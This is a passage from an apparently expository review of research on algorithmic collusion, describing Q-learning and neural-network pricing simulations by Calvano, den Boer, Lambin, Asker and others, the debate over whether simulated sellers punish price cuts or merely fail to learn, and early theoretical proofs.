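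To check that their results didn't depend on a lucky choice of learning settings, the economists combined 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 values of β, which controls how fast exploration fades. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. Through random exploration alone, a seller visits each table entry about 4 times when exploration fades fastest, which is barely enough to learn anything, and about 450 times when it fades slowest.

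The experiment needed a stopping rule because no theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds if that never happened. Nearly every session settled. Settling took about 400,000 rounds with little exploration, several million with a lot, and an average of 850,000 at the midpoint of the grid. Exploration accounts for most of this time. At the midpoint, a seller still picks 37 per cent of its prices at random after 100,000 rounds, so its rival has no steady behaviour to learn about.

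Once the sellers had settled, they earned far more than under competition. Their profit gain, Δ, is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at joint monopoly profit. Averaged over the sessions at each point of the grid, Δ lay between 70 and 90 per cent. It averaged 85 per cent at α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the representative combination that the economists chose for closer study. If two sellers both charge 1.78, each earns about 0.322 a round and Δ is 87 per cent, close to that average. Buyers then pay a fifth more per unit than under competition. By the demand formula, they lose about 0.27 a round in consumer surplus, while the sellers together gain 0.20.

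The sellers reached these profits in different ways. In 28 per cent of the representative sessions they settled on the same constant price, and in another 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices. The remaining sessions ended in cycles, mostly of two rounds. A two-round cycle may simply approximate a price between two points on the grid. Longer cycles, which occurred in 12 per cent of sessions, were associated with lower profits and look more like imperfect coordination.

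In about half of the representative sessions, the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium on the path of play (the states that actually arose). In the other half, at least one seller made a mistake, usually a tiny one. Across all sessions, the average seller fell 0.2 per cent short of its achievable profit, sometimes because the ideal price was not on the grid. The sellers very rarely reached a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires a best reply in all 225 states, including many they had seen only by accident early on.

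Calvano and colleagues conclude that the high prices do not depend on mistakes, since Δ was just as high in sessions where neither seller was making one. The figures support that, but they also show that profit hardly depended on whether the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium. Δ averaged 85 per cent in the sessions that reached one and, by subtraction, 84 per cent in the others.

### Forcing a price cut

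To see why the sellers do not undercut each other, the economists waited until a session had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first seller returned to its own in the next round.

In the sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, one seller was forced to charge 1.58 for one round. It earned about 0.353 in that round instead of 0.322. In the next round, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to an average of 1.54, and the deviating seller lowered its own price slightly further, to about 1.55. At these average prices the deviating seller earned roughly 0.25, losing more than twice what it had gained from the cut. Both prices then rose, and in most sessions they returned to their starting level after 5 to 7 rounds. Over the whole episode, the deviating seller lost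 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, or about two-thirds of one round's earnings. The punishment was mild, since prices never fell to the competitive benchmark, but it made the cut unprofitable in 96 per cent of these sessions. Other cuts from other starting prices gave similar results.

Small cuts produce a more surprising response, in which both sellers end up charging much less than the price that set it off. If the deviating seller lowers its price from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival drops to about 1.54, and the deviating seller follows it down to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is what a punishment would look like, because a system drifting back to its resting point after a disturbance would not first move further away from it. They also find that, across the grid, settings with harsher punishments tend to have higher profits (a correlation of 0.76). Lopes de Moraes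 and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduce the pattern but dispute that it deters deviations.

A program that remembers only one round cannot count how many rounds of punishment are left, but the punishment can still end gradually because each pair of low prices leads to the next pair. From almost any starting point, the sellers first move to a pair of similar low prices and then raise them step by step to the long-run price. In 92 per cent of the representative sessions, the sellers would return to their long-run prices from any of the 225 possible states.

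None of the sessions produced a grim trigger. The economists attribute this to exploration, since sellers often cut their prices at random early on and strategies that recover from these accidents do better.

### Sellers who cannot or need not fear punishment

If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, prices should fall when retaliation is impossible or does not matter. Calvano and colleagues first removed the sellers' memory. The profit gain shrank to little more than the coarse price grid would produce alone. The grid produces a gain because the competitive benchmark lies between two grid prices, and if both sellers choose the higher one, Δ is about 12 per cent.

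The economists then made the sellers less patient. Δ fell steadily as they lowered the discount factor, reaching 16 per cent at δ = 0.35. At lower values of δ it rose slightly, which the theory of repeated games does not predict. They suspect a side effect of the learning rule. Lowering δ shrinks the values stored in the table, so each new profit carries more weight and older profits lose their influence faster.

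These results differ from Waltman and Kaymak's, in which memoryless programs were the furthest from competition. Q-learning does not raise prices in every market, and here it did so only when the sellers had a memory and gave weight to future profits. But removing memory also makes the learning problem far easier. A memoryless seller has 15 table entries to fill instead of 3,375, and at the representative setting it tries each price thousands of times at random. It might therefore compete because it has learned better, rather than because it can no longer punish price cuts.

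### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues repeated the representative experiment with one feature of the market changed at a time.

| Market | Profit gain Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies at random, small shocks | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger shocks | 70% |
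| Products are perfect substitutes | above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, and Δ does fall. But part of the fall occurs because the algorithms have more to learn with the same amount of exploration. The table has about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four. When the economists let three sellers explore more and learn more gradually, Δ rose from 64 to about 75 per cent.

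When costs are unequal, the sellers have to settle how to share the extra profit as well as how high to price, and cartel managers often quarrel over the split. The programs still reached high prices, but they divided the gains in favour of the less efficient seller. With unit costs of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of a seller's profit to its competitive profit was about a quarter larger for the high-cost seller than for the low-cost one. Joint profit would have been higher if the efficient seller had served more of the market, so the lower Δ reflects how the sellers divided the market more than a failure to coordinate.

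Random entry weakened collusive strategies the most. An outsider joins the market, stays for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, and then leaves. Fewer than 10 per cent of sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Prices still stayed above the competitive level, but the threat of punishment seems less likely to explain them here than in any other variation.

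The programs also did badly against unfamiliar rivals. After the sessions had settled, the economists paired each seller with one from another session and switched exploration off. Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each program's strategy fitted only the rival it had trained with. The new pairs then adjusted and settled in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, though at somewhat lower profits. A program that a firm had trained in a private simulation would therefore still need to learn in the real market, but perhaps much less than if it started from nothing.

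### Sellers who take turns

Two pricing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) therefore has them take turns, using a model that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published in 1988. Each seller sets a price, keeps it while the rival moves, and then sets a new one. Calvano and his co-authors object that real software can reprice at any time, and that having to keep a price for two rounds may itself make coordination easier.

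Klein's sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, so all buyers choose the cheaper seller. Each seller chooses among seven prices between 0 and 1, and its table has a row for each price the rival might currently be charging, which makes 49 entries instead of 3,375. A seller can still respond to a price cut, because the rival's current price is the one the rival chose on its last move.

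After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a Nash equilibrium with a fixed price and profits above the competitive level. In 241 of them, the sellers charged the monopoly price of 0.5. Klein then forced one seller in each of these 241 runs to cut its price. The cut set off a downward spiral in prices that cost the seller more than it had gained. After a few rounds, the price in individual runs jumped straight back to 0.5. Because the jumps came in different rounds, the average price across runs recovered gradually, as in the experiment with simultaneous pricing.

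With 25 possible prices, the sellers almost never reached an equilibrium. Most runs ended in Edgeworth cycles, in which two sellers undercut each other by small steps until one of them jumps to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Petrol prices in many cities follow this pattern. In the simulated cycles, the same seller makes the jump every time. It loses its customers until the rival's next move, while the rival benefits from the higher price without that loss. The rival is typically playing a best reply, but the seller that jumps could earn more with a different strategy.

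These cycles keep average prices above the competitive level, so they count as algorithmic collusion under the outcome definition. They do not meet the strategy definition, because one seller mistakenly gives up profit. A modest refinement of the price list moved most runs from one category to the other.

Ballestero (2026) extended Klein's market by letting the sellers' costs fluctuate at random. Profits stayed above the competitive level. When the fluctuations were small, the sellers could still coordinate on a fixed price or a cycle, but with larger fluctuations only price wars remained.

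### When sellers cannot tell a price cut from bad luck

In all these markets the sellers can see exactly what their rivals charged. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a harder case, in which each firm sees only a market price that also depends on random demand. A low price may then mean that a rival has cheated or that demand was weak. If firms always blamed weak demand, a rival could cheat without being punished. Their theory therefore predicts occasional price wars even when all the firms are cooperating.

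In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learners into an adapted version of this market and found that they can learn to collude there too, given enough time. Low prices set off price wars, which start harshly and gradually fade. Bad demand shocks trigger these wars, as deviations do. This makes collusion less profitable and would also make it harder for an authority to recognise, because prices would sometimes collapse for no visible reason.

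### Neural networks in place of tables

A Q-learning table has separate entries for prices of 1.74 and 1.78, so learning that one is profitable doesn't change the program's estimate for the other. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of all prices together, so what the program learns about one price can also change its estimates for nearby prices. Calvano and colleagues expected such programs to learn faster.

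Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tests this expectation in the same market with a method called soft actor-critic. Each seller has two networks. The critic estimates how profitable each price is, given last round's prices, and the actor turns these estimates into a bell curve from which the program draws its next price. The curve can be narrow where the estimates clearly favour one price and wide where they do not, so exploration no longer follows a fixed schedule. The method also maximises average rather than discounted profit, which avoids the numerical problems Q-learning has when δ is very close to 1.

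The programs learned within about 50,000 rounds. If sellers set a new price every hour, that is almost six years, compared with 97 years for the 850,000 rounds of the earlier experiment. But they also learned to charge much less. Over 100 runs, Δ ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and averaged about 30 per cent. Sellers picking prices at random would do better, gaining about 40 per cent by Frick's benchmark. With three sellers, the average was about 25 per cent.

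Frick also forced price cuts, and 36 per cent of them were unprofitable. The average response in those cases was a single round of punishment followed by a gradual return to the old price. In one run that Frick examined in detail, the sellers forgave small cuts but answered large ones by moving permanently to a price near the competitive benchmark.

The 36 per cent is hard to interpret, because 41 per cent of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. Near the competitive benchmark, a seller gains little from a cut, so there is little to deter. Even at a Δ of 30 per cent, which corresponds to a common price of about 1.56, the best possible cut raises a seller's profit by only 1 per cent for one round, compared with 10 per cent at a price of 1.78. The punishments these networks learned had much smaller gains to offset than those of the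 Q-learners. In most cases they still failed to make a cut unprofitable, though the seller would usually have gained almost nothing from it.

Another common method, proximal policy optimisation, took only about 5,000 rounds in Frick's trials to reach a Δ above 80 per cent. The sellers charged these near-monopoly prices whatever their rivals did, so anyone with a better program could have undercut them at no risk. The previous method, which also relies on neural networks, had produced modest prices with some punishment. Pai and colleagues find the same variety across the wider literature, where some networks compete, some cycle and some keep prices high. They warn that high prices can be an artefact of how the networks train, for example of learning from stored records of rounds in which the rival still behaved differently.

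### From simulated markets to real ones

A simulation can prove that algorithmic collusion is possible. Two Q-learning sellers, each using a table of numbers updated by a one-line formula, reached high prices in session after session, and the economists could check every step. They could also change one feature of the market and rerun the simulation a thousand times, which no competition authority can do with a real market.

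It is unclear how often this happens in real markets. Bichler and colleagues suggest that collusion in a simple simulated market strongly indicates that it may also occur in more complex ones, but the experiments give reason for doubt. When an outsider came and went at random, equilibrium play almost disappeared, and when Klein's sellers had more prices to choose from, most of their stable agreements turned into price cycles. Calvano and colleagues tested such complications one at a time, whereas real markets have many at once.

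The simulations also give both sellers the same software, usually with the same settings, which may make coordination easier than it would be between competitors using different software. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Δ measures profit only after the sellers have settled, so it leaves out any profit they lost during hundreds of thousands of rounds of experimentation.

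Calvano and colleagues point to a further gap involving lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand. If a seller finds a cheaper supplier and permanently lowers its price, its rival sees the new price but not the reason for it. Retaliating starts a price war over an ordinary cost saving, but failing to retaliate encourages other sellers to cut prices even when their costs haven't fallen. The 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues did not test this situation.

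## Do the simulated sellers punish, or have they failed to learn?

When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price in their 2020 experiment, both sellers charged low prices for several rounds, and the first seller earned less overall than it would have without the cut. The economists concluded that their programs had learned to punish. Other researchers have since rebuilt the experiment with fewer prices, without memory or with different learning rules. Several of them think prices stayed high mainly because the programs had not learned to compete.

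### Checking every pair of strategies

Den Boer and colleagues could see which pair of strategies each simulation ended in, because their two-price market has only 256 possible pairs. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with the learning rate and discount factor of the 2020 experiment, but made exploration fade 25 times faster because two prices need less of it.

At first, a growing share of runs moved to always charging the low price. A few began to adopt grim trigger after round 6,633, when exploration had fallen far enough to make it an equilibrium. Almost no pair played win-stay lose-shift before it became an equilibrium in round 12,308, but its share then grew until about round 40,000. The runs ended as follows.

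| Final pair of strategies | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both win-stay lose-shift | 41% |
| Both grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always low | 3.6% |
| Not an equilibrium | about 53% |

Both sellers nevertheless charged the high price in about 75 per cent of the final rounds. The two collusive equilibria can account for at most 43 percentage points of that, so more than two-fifths of the high-price rounds came from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

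Some of those pairs may still have been colluding. Den Boer's team requires each seller to respond correctly in all four states, including states that never arise once prices have settled. Suppose one seller plays grim trigger and the other win-stay lose-shift. At δ = 0.95 neither would gain by cutting its price, so the threat of punishment keeps both prices high. The pair still counts as a non-equilibrium, because the two would respond badly to each other if a price changed by accident. The 53 per cent therefore includes both sellers who are missing an easy profit and sellers who would go wrong only in situations they never meet.

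The simulations also show why learning to collude takes so long. To adopt win-stay lose-shift, both sellers must learn to charge the high price again after a round in which both charged it. At first they reach that state only when both pick the high price at random in the same round, which happens about once in 47 rounds at round 12,308 and once in 12,000 by round 40,000. Both must also learn this at roughly the same time. If only one does, that seller earns 0.1180 while its rival undercuts it, and it soon goes back to the low price.

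Slower fading of exploration gives the sellers more chances to reach a collusive equilibrium. The share of runs ending in one of the two collusive equilibria rose from 1 per cent with the fastest fading to 55 per cent with the slowest, but hardly grew over the last tenfold slowdown. Starting exploration at 29 per cent made win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium from the first round, but this did not help, and only about 36 per cent of those runs reached it.

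### What a forced price cut can reveal

Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies, for sellers A and B, that looks collusive in the forced-cut test but isn't. Both sellers charge the high price after any round in which their prices matched. If A cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price, as under win-stay lose-shift, and the cut loses A money at any discount factor above 0.27. But if B cuts its price, both return to the high price immediately. B could therefore charge the low price in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, because A would keep charging the high price. A test that forced a cut only on A would show a punishment and a recovery, but would miss that B could profit by cutting its price.

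Another weakness of the test is that the deviating seller returns to its learned strategy after the forced cut, and that strategy may be the reason it loses money. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) gives an extreme example. The sellers had five possible prices, and each could remember only its own last price, so neither could react to the other. Over 100 simulations, their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival carried on as before. The deviating seller then lowered its price even further before returning to the old level, and lost profit by doing so.

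This seller in effect punishes itself. It always follows a price cut with another low price, so its table records that cuts earn little. To discover the mistake, it would have to cut its price and then depart from its usual response in the next round, which requires two random choices in a row. These hardly ever happen once exploration has almost ended. Courthoud notes that this behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion, since a scheme rewards high prices and punishes cuts. But the rival does not punish the cuts, so a seller with better software could undercut that rival indefinitely.

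The best-reply calculations by Calvano and colleagues are a more reliable check. Den Boer and colleagues object that strategies only slightly short of the best reply show, at most, that the sellers are near some equilibrium, not necessarily a collusive one. This objection seems too strong, because if both sellers charge 1.78 and neither could gain by changing its strategy, each must respond to the other's price cuts in a way that makes them unprofitable. About half of the representative sessions reached an equilibrium on the path of play.

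The other sessions were close to an equilibrium. If a rival kept its price at 1.78 whatever happened, a seller could earn about 10 per cent more in every round by cutting its own price. Yet the average seller in the 2020 experiment earned only 0.2 per cent less than it would have with its best reply. Most sellers must therefore have faced rivals that reacted to price cuts strongly enough to remove nearly all the gain.

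However, Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, as well as price cuts, set off aggressive price wars. Calvano and colleagues still count this pattern as genuine collusion. Some of the simulated sellers even settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished moves away from them. This behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, because the folk theorem allows both very good and very bad outcomes.

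### Estimates left over from experimenting

Lambin (2024) argues in *Less than meets the eye* that the high prices and the apparent punishments both come from the way the sellers experiment. Each seller forms its first estimates while its rival is also trying prices at random. A price that does well then may do badly once the rival's behaviour has settled. But a seller revises its estimate for a price only when it uses that price again, so outdated estimates can survive long after experimentation has faded. Since both sellers stop experimenting together, each may test a price cut against the other's settled behaviour too rarely to learn that it is profitable.

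These old estimates could also produce something that looks like punishment. A forced cut takes the sellers to a pair of prices they have rarely seen since the experimenting phase, so they fall back on what they learned then. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best of the fifteen prices against a rival who prices at random is about 1.58. In the 2020 experiment, rivals responded to a cut from 1.78 with an average price of about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. That is close enough to 1.58 to make Lambin's explanation plausible, and the explanation would also account for the price wars that follow price rises. It does not by itself explain why the sellers then return to their old prices in most sessions.

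A reaction that arises this way can still make price cuts unprofitable, but Lambin disputes that it is why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that it is, because their sellers without memory had a profit gain Δ only slightly above the 12 per cent that the price grid produces alone. Lambin replicated their experiment and found supracompetitive prices without memory too, which the abstract presents as a refutation. But that result is decisive only if prices stay well above what the grid alone would produce. If Δ without memory were 15 per cent, punishment could still explain most of the original 85 per cent, but if it were 70 per cent, punishment could explain very little.

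### Sellers that cannot make threats

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) studied sellers that could not make threats, because their pricing programs had no memory and were designed to maximize only the current round's profit. Two firms sold identical products that cost 2 to make and chose among 100 prices up to 10. All buyers went to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. Competition should have brought the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest prices above cost.

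These programs always chose the price with the highest entry in the table, never one at random. Each entry started at a random value between 10 and 20, above the 8 that even a monopolist could earn. At first, every price therefore earned less than its entry, so the program lowered that entry and moved on to another price whose entry was still higher. Computer scientists call this method optimistic initialisation.

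In all 100 runs the firms settled far above the competitive price, with a lowest final price of 5.06 and a median of 8.34. In one run they settled at 8.89 in round 1,645, after matching each other's price 22 times. At that price each earned about 3.45. Either could have charged 8.79, taken the whole market and earned 6.79. But a firm that had tried 8.79 when its rival charged less had earned nothing, which pushed its estimate of the profit at that price below 3.45. Because it did not explore at random, it never tried 8.79 again.

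The search tends to end at a high price because a low one rarely earns enough to stop it. Two firms that share the market at a price of 3 earn only 0.50 each, so many other entries in their tables are still higher and the programs keep searching. If both firms happen to charge the same high price late in the search, the profit may exceed every remaining estimate, and the search ends there.

Asker's team then let the programs learn from prices they had not chosen. After each round, a program calculated what each of the 100 prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated the entry for every price. If two firms both charged 8.89, their programs would now calculate after one round that 8.79 would have earned almost twice as much. All 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds.

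Such calculations require the program to know the demand curve and its rival's price. In a less demanding version, the program knew only that people buy less as the price rises. If it sold nothing at 6, it could infer that it would have sold nothing at 7 either, and lower its estimates for both prices. The median final price was again 2.13, although one run ended at 3.84. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) argue in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* that even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way, and that commercial software probably does too.

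Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that optimistic initialisation had caused the high prices. In a similar market, where production cost 1 and buyers would pay up to 2, memoryless sellers with optimistic starting values again settled on high prices. When the economists instead used neutral starting values and let the sellers explore at random, with exploration fading over time, the sellers almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

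Random exploration works because it makes sellers retry prices they had rejected. A seller that shares the market at a high price will occasionally try a slightly lower one, win all the buyers and record the gain. On this schedule each seller makes about 2,500 random choices, or about 170 for each of its fifteen prices, so one bad result from a price has little lasting effect.

The reply also tested whether patience matters, this time with sellers that could remember the previous round. With random exploration, prices were competitive when δ was close to 0, and sellers earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit when δ was high enough. With optimistic starting values, prices were high even when δ was so close to 0 that future punishment could not matter. Forced price cuts led to punishment among the patient sellers that had explored at random, but not among the optimistic sellers that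 lacked memory or patience.

Asker and colleagues had found random experiments much less effective, but they added the experiments to programs that already had optimistic starting values and stopped them after a limited time. Calvano's team removed the optimistic values. Both teams find that memoryless sellers charge less when they experiment more. They differ mainly over whether a real firm would experiment enough, which Asker and colleagues doubt because random prices cost money.

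Researchers also disagree about sellers that have a memory and care about the future. Asker and colleagues found that when these sellers updated every entry in their tables, prices still rose above the competitive level, though much less than when they updated one entry at a time. They attribute part of the rise to the threat of lower future profits but, after comparing these sellers with memoryless ones, conclude that a significant part has nothing to do with punishment. Calvano and colleagues emphasise the part due to punishment. Asker's programs estimated the value of other prices as if rivals behaved competitively, which should make collusion harder to learn, but some of them learned it anyway.

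### Do more capable programs collude less?

If high prices come from poor learning, programs that learn better should compete. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analysed two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. If the learners keep exploring at a constant rate, they do not end up cooperating. If exploration fades too quickly, they can get stuck cooperating because it happened to look better at the time, and each further round of cooperation confirms the error. In the paper's simulations of sellers that chose quantities and remembered one round, those still exploring 10 per cent of the time at the end of training cooperated less than those whose exploration had fallen to 0.1 per cent.

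That is consistent with den Boer's two-price simulations, in which more exploration led to more collusion, because the extra exploration there came from slower fading and eventually stopped. When den Boer and colleagues instead held exploration at 10 per cent throughout, they also found substantially less collusion. A long experimenting phase helps sellers find collusive strategies, but if they never stop experimenting, they keep disturbing those strategies.

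Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already suspected imperfect exploration in a different market, where programs used batteries to buy and sell electricity. The programs could not see one another's actions directly and learned only from past market prices and their own profits, yet they soon behaved as if colluding. The economists found that a regulator could bring the market closer to the socially desirable outcome by intervening while the programs were learning.

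Abada and colleagues also replaced Q-learning with three other methods, including an actor-critic method similar to Frick's, and the apparent collusion disappeared. An actor-critic seller competing against a Q-learning seller exploited the simpler program and earned more. Abada and colleagues conclude that technical progress may sometimes reduce algorithmic collusion.

Other results make that hard to generalise. Frick's actor-critic sellers kept about 30 per cent of the possible profit gain, and another neural-network method reached more than 80 per cent while hardly reacting to rivals. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that slightly more complex algorithms, including one that learns to model the other sellers directly, can overcome common objections to algorithmic collusion. A program can be better at finding profitable price cuts, which pushes prices down, at predicting retaliation,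 which pushes them up, or at both.

Punishment and faulty learning can also occur in the same kind of market. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which informed traders used reinforcement learning. They found that the traders could reach collusive profits either through punishment or through biases they shared because they learned in similar ways.

### Would the results matter to a real firm?

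A firm that uses a pricing program cares about what it earns while the program learns. At the discount factor of 0.95 used in the 2020 experiment, den Boer and colleagues calculate that profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of total discounted profit. The sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and in the first 165 they chose almost every price at random.

The simulated sellers still earned more than competitive sellers during that time, but only because the economists had set most of the fifteen available prices above the competitive one. Two sellers who pick among these prices at random earn about 0.280 each per round, compared with 0.223 under competition. If the available prices are spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing earns only 0.172.

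Firms that reprice daily have a δ of about 0.9999, so 0.95 exaggerates the problem. But a higher δ also makes learning harder. The correct table entries grow very large as δ approaches 1, and the programs may stop exploring before their estimates reach those values. In the two-price market, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero, even when exploration faded more slowly.

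Den Boer and colleagues also asked whether a firm would want to use Q-learning. They compared it with Exp3, a standard memoryless method that chooses a price more often the more that price has earned so far. The table shows each firm's discounted profit at δ = 0.9999, on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is joint monopoly.

| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
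| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both firms earn less if both switch to it, so the choice of software is itself a prisoner's dilemma. But the figures provide little evidence about sellers that have already learned to collude. They cover about 84,500 rounds, and at the end the Q-learners still choose about 70 per cent of their prices at random. Their score of 0.49 is about what two firms would earn by pricing at random throughout.

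Letting firms choose their software does not necessarily restore competition, either. *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) models two firms that both use Q-learning but choose their own settings, each knowing that the other does the same. If their machines have limited capacity, every equilibrium in their choice of settings involves some algorithmic collusion, although in simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the firms' choice of exploration rates reduces it. The model counts only long-run profits and does not let firms abandon Q-learning. Abada and colleagues let firms choose between simple and more sophisticated programs, and find that they may end up competing. They suggest that choosing an overly simple program could be a sign of tacit collusion, since a firm acting alone would do better with a more capable one.

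### Retraining one seller and changing partners

Courthoud proposes retraining sellers to detect collusion. The examiner freezes one seller's strategy, resets the other's exploration to its starting level and lets it learn again. In the simulations, the retrained seller found a more profitable strategy if the two had been charging high prices, but not if its rival always charged the competitive price.

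The retrained seller's success casts doubt on the claim that punishment was keeping prices high. Against a rival that plays grim trigger, a patient seller would return to the high price after retraining and earn no more than before. Courthoud's test would therefore miss a perfectly collusive pair and flag one that had failed to learn. Courthoud's explanation is that the programs do learn to punish, but imperfectly, so a retrained seller can find a sequence of prices that avoids the punishment. Sellers had much less room to improve in the 2020 experiment, perhaps because it used a finer price grid than Courthoud's baseline, which has only five prices.

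The full test would be impractical in a real market, because every rival would have to stop learning while one firm charged random prices for months. So Courthoud also tried retraining a program on the firm's own recent records. The retrained program chose more competitive prices when the sellers had been colluding and kept its prices when they had not. But in the standard setting, where sellers could see each other's past prices, its profits did not rise significantly. A regulator would have to treat the change in prices as the warning sign, without proof that the change would have raised profits.

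When Calvano's team paired sellers from different sessions in the 2020 experiment, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. Sellers that charged a high price whatever their rival did would have kept charging it against a new rival, so the fall shows that the learned strategies depended on the rival's behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of the failure-to-learn explanation, but it does not rule out Lambin's version, since programs relying on old estimates would also react badly to a new rival's unfamiliar prices.

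Den Boer and colleagues doubt that private training could get around these problems. A program can master Go by playing against itself because the rules are built in, but a pricing program can learn how customers respond only from real customers. Even setting the starting values in the 2020 experiment requires knowing the profit function, which a firm entering a new market would not know.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

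Another simulation could settle some of these disputes. Lambin and Calvano's team report different results for memoryless sellers in what should be the same market, and a shared set of programs and settings would show why. Nobody has established how much of the price rise among patient sellers would remain if punishment were impossible and everything else, including the difficulty of the learning task, stayed the same. It is also unclear how many of den Boer's non-equilibrium pairs would lose money by cutting their prices, though with only 256 pairs this is easy to calculate.

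Other disagreements are about the meaning of a word. Calvano and colleagues wrote that the programs "systematically" learn to collude. Den Boer and colleagues take the word to mean "every time" and reject the claim because fewer than half of their runs reached a collusive equilibrium. A reader who takes it to mean "regularly" could accept both the figures and the claim. Similarly, everyone knows that the programs retaliate against price rises, but people disagree about whether such a crude reaction counts as a reward-punishment scheme.

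The word "autonomous" is more contentious. Den Boer and colleagues argued in 2022 that all algorithmic collusion is pre-programmed, because an algorithm only does what its code specifies and anyone who studied the equations could have seen that collusive equilibria existed. Calvano's team uses the word to mean that nobody told the programs to collude. Both claims can be true. A court would care more about whether the firms' managers knew what the software was likely to do.

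In their final version, published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues put more weight on the conditions of the experiment. Both sellers must use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and must start at the same moment. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this. That is partly a factual claim, and according to the 2022 paper, the results would probably hold if firms chose somewhat different learning and exploration rates, though this was less certain for different starting times.

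Den Boer and colleagues do not rule out autonomous collusion, but they see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to run a cartel or write collusion into the code. According to the 2022 paper, a convincing example would need to involve random demand that the firms do not know in advance, let them start at different times, and count profits from the first round. The algorithm would also have to do well against both competitive rivals and copies of itself. Such a program would probably combine a collusive strategy, a competitive one and a way to choose between them. Den Boer and Meylahn had already designed an algorithm of this kind in 2020. But a firm that installed it would be choosing software built to look for collusion, which is a different concern from two ordinary profit-seeking programs learning to collude on their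 own.

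## What has been proved about trial-and-error learners

A proof can settle disputes like the one between Lambin and Calvano's team over memoryless sellers, because it covers every run and shows which features of the programs produce the high prices. But proofs about programs that learn from each other are hard to find, and the ones economists have found all simplify the market, the programs or both.

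### Turning random learning into smooth equations

Two competing Q-learners are hard to analyse because they pick some actions at random, their estimates change in jumps, and each changes the data the other learns from. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, remove the randomness by letting the learners update ever more often, with proportionally smaller updates. By a law of large numbers, the path of the estimates then approaches the solution of a system of differential equations. The approximation suits markets where sellers reprice very often and no single sale matters much.

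The equations are still hard to analyse because they change abruptly whenever a program's preferred action changes, and because two programs with two actions each have four estimates, whose joint path can be chaotic. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore prove their main result only for programs that start with identical estimates, which leaves two estimates to track. Their simulations suggest that programs with unequal starting estimates behave similarly. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) studies programs that explore at different rates, but only through simulations.

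### How the estimates come to move together

In the main example, two players each hold $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split the result equally. If g is 1.8 and both invest, each ends up with $3.60. If neither invests, each keeps $2. If only one invests, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing means cooperating.

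Banchio and Mantegazza let two memoryless Q-learners play this game with a constant exploration rate of 10 per cent. Half of the random picks matched the preferred action, so each learner took its less preferred action in 5 per cent of rounds. When g was close to 1, the learners learned to defect. When g was larger, they cooperated most of the time, with short spells of defection.

The cycle behind this pattern can start with both programs defecting and earning 2 each, less than they earned when both cooperated. Their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because each program now cooperates in only one round in twenty, so these estimates still reflect the higher earnings from before. Soon the estimate for cooperating is the higher one in both programs, and they switch to cooperating at almost the same time.

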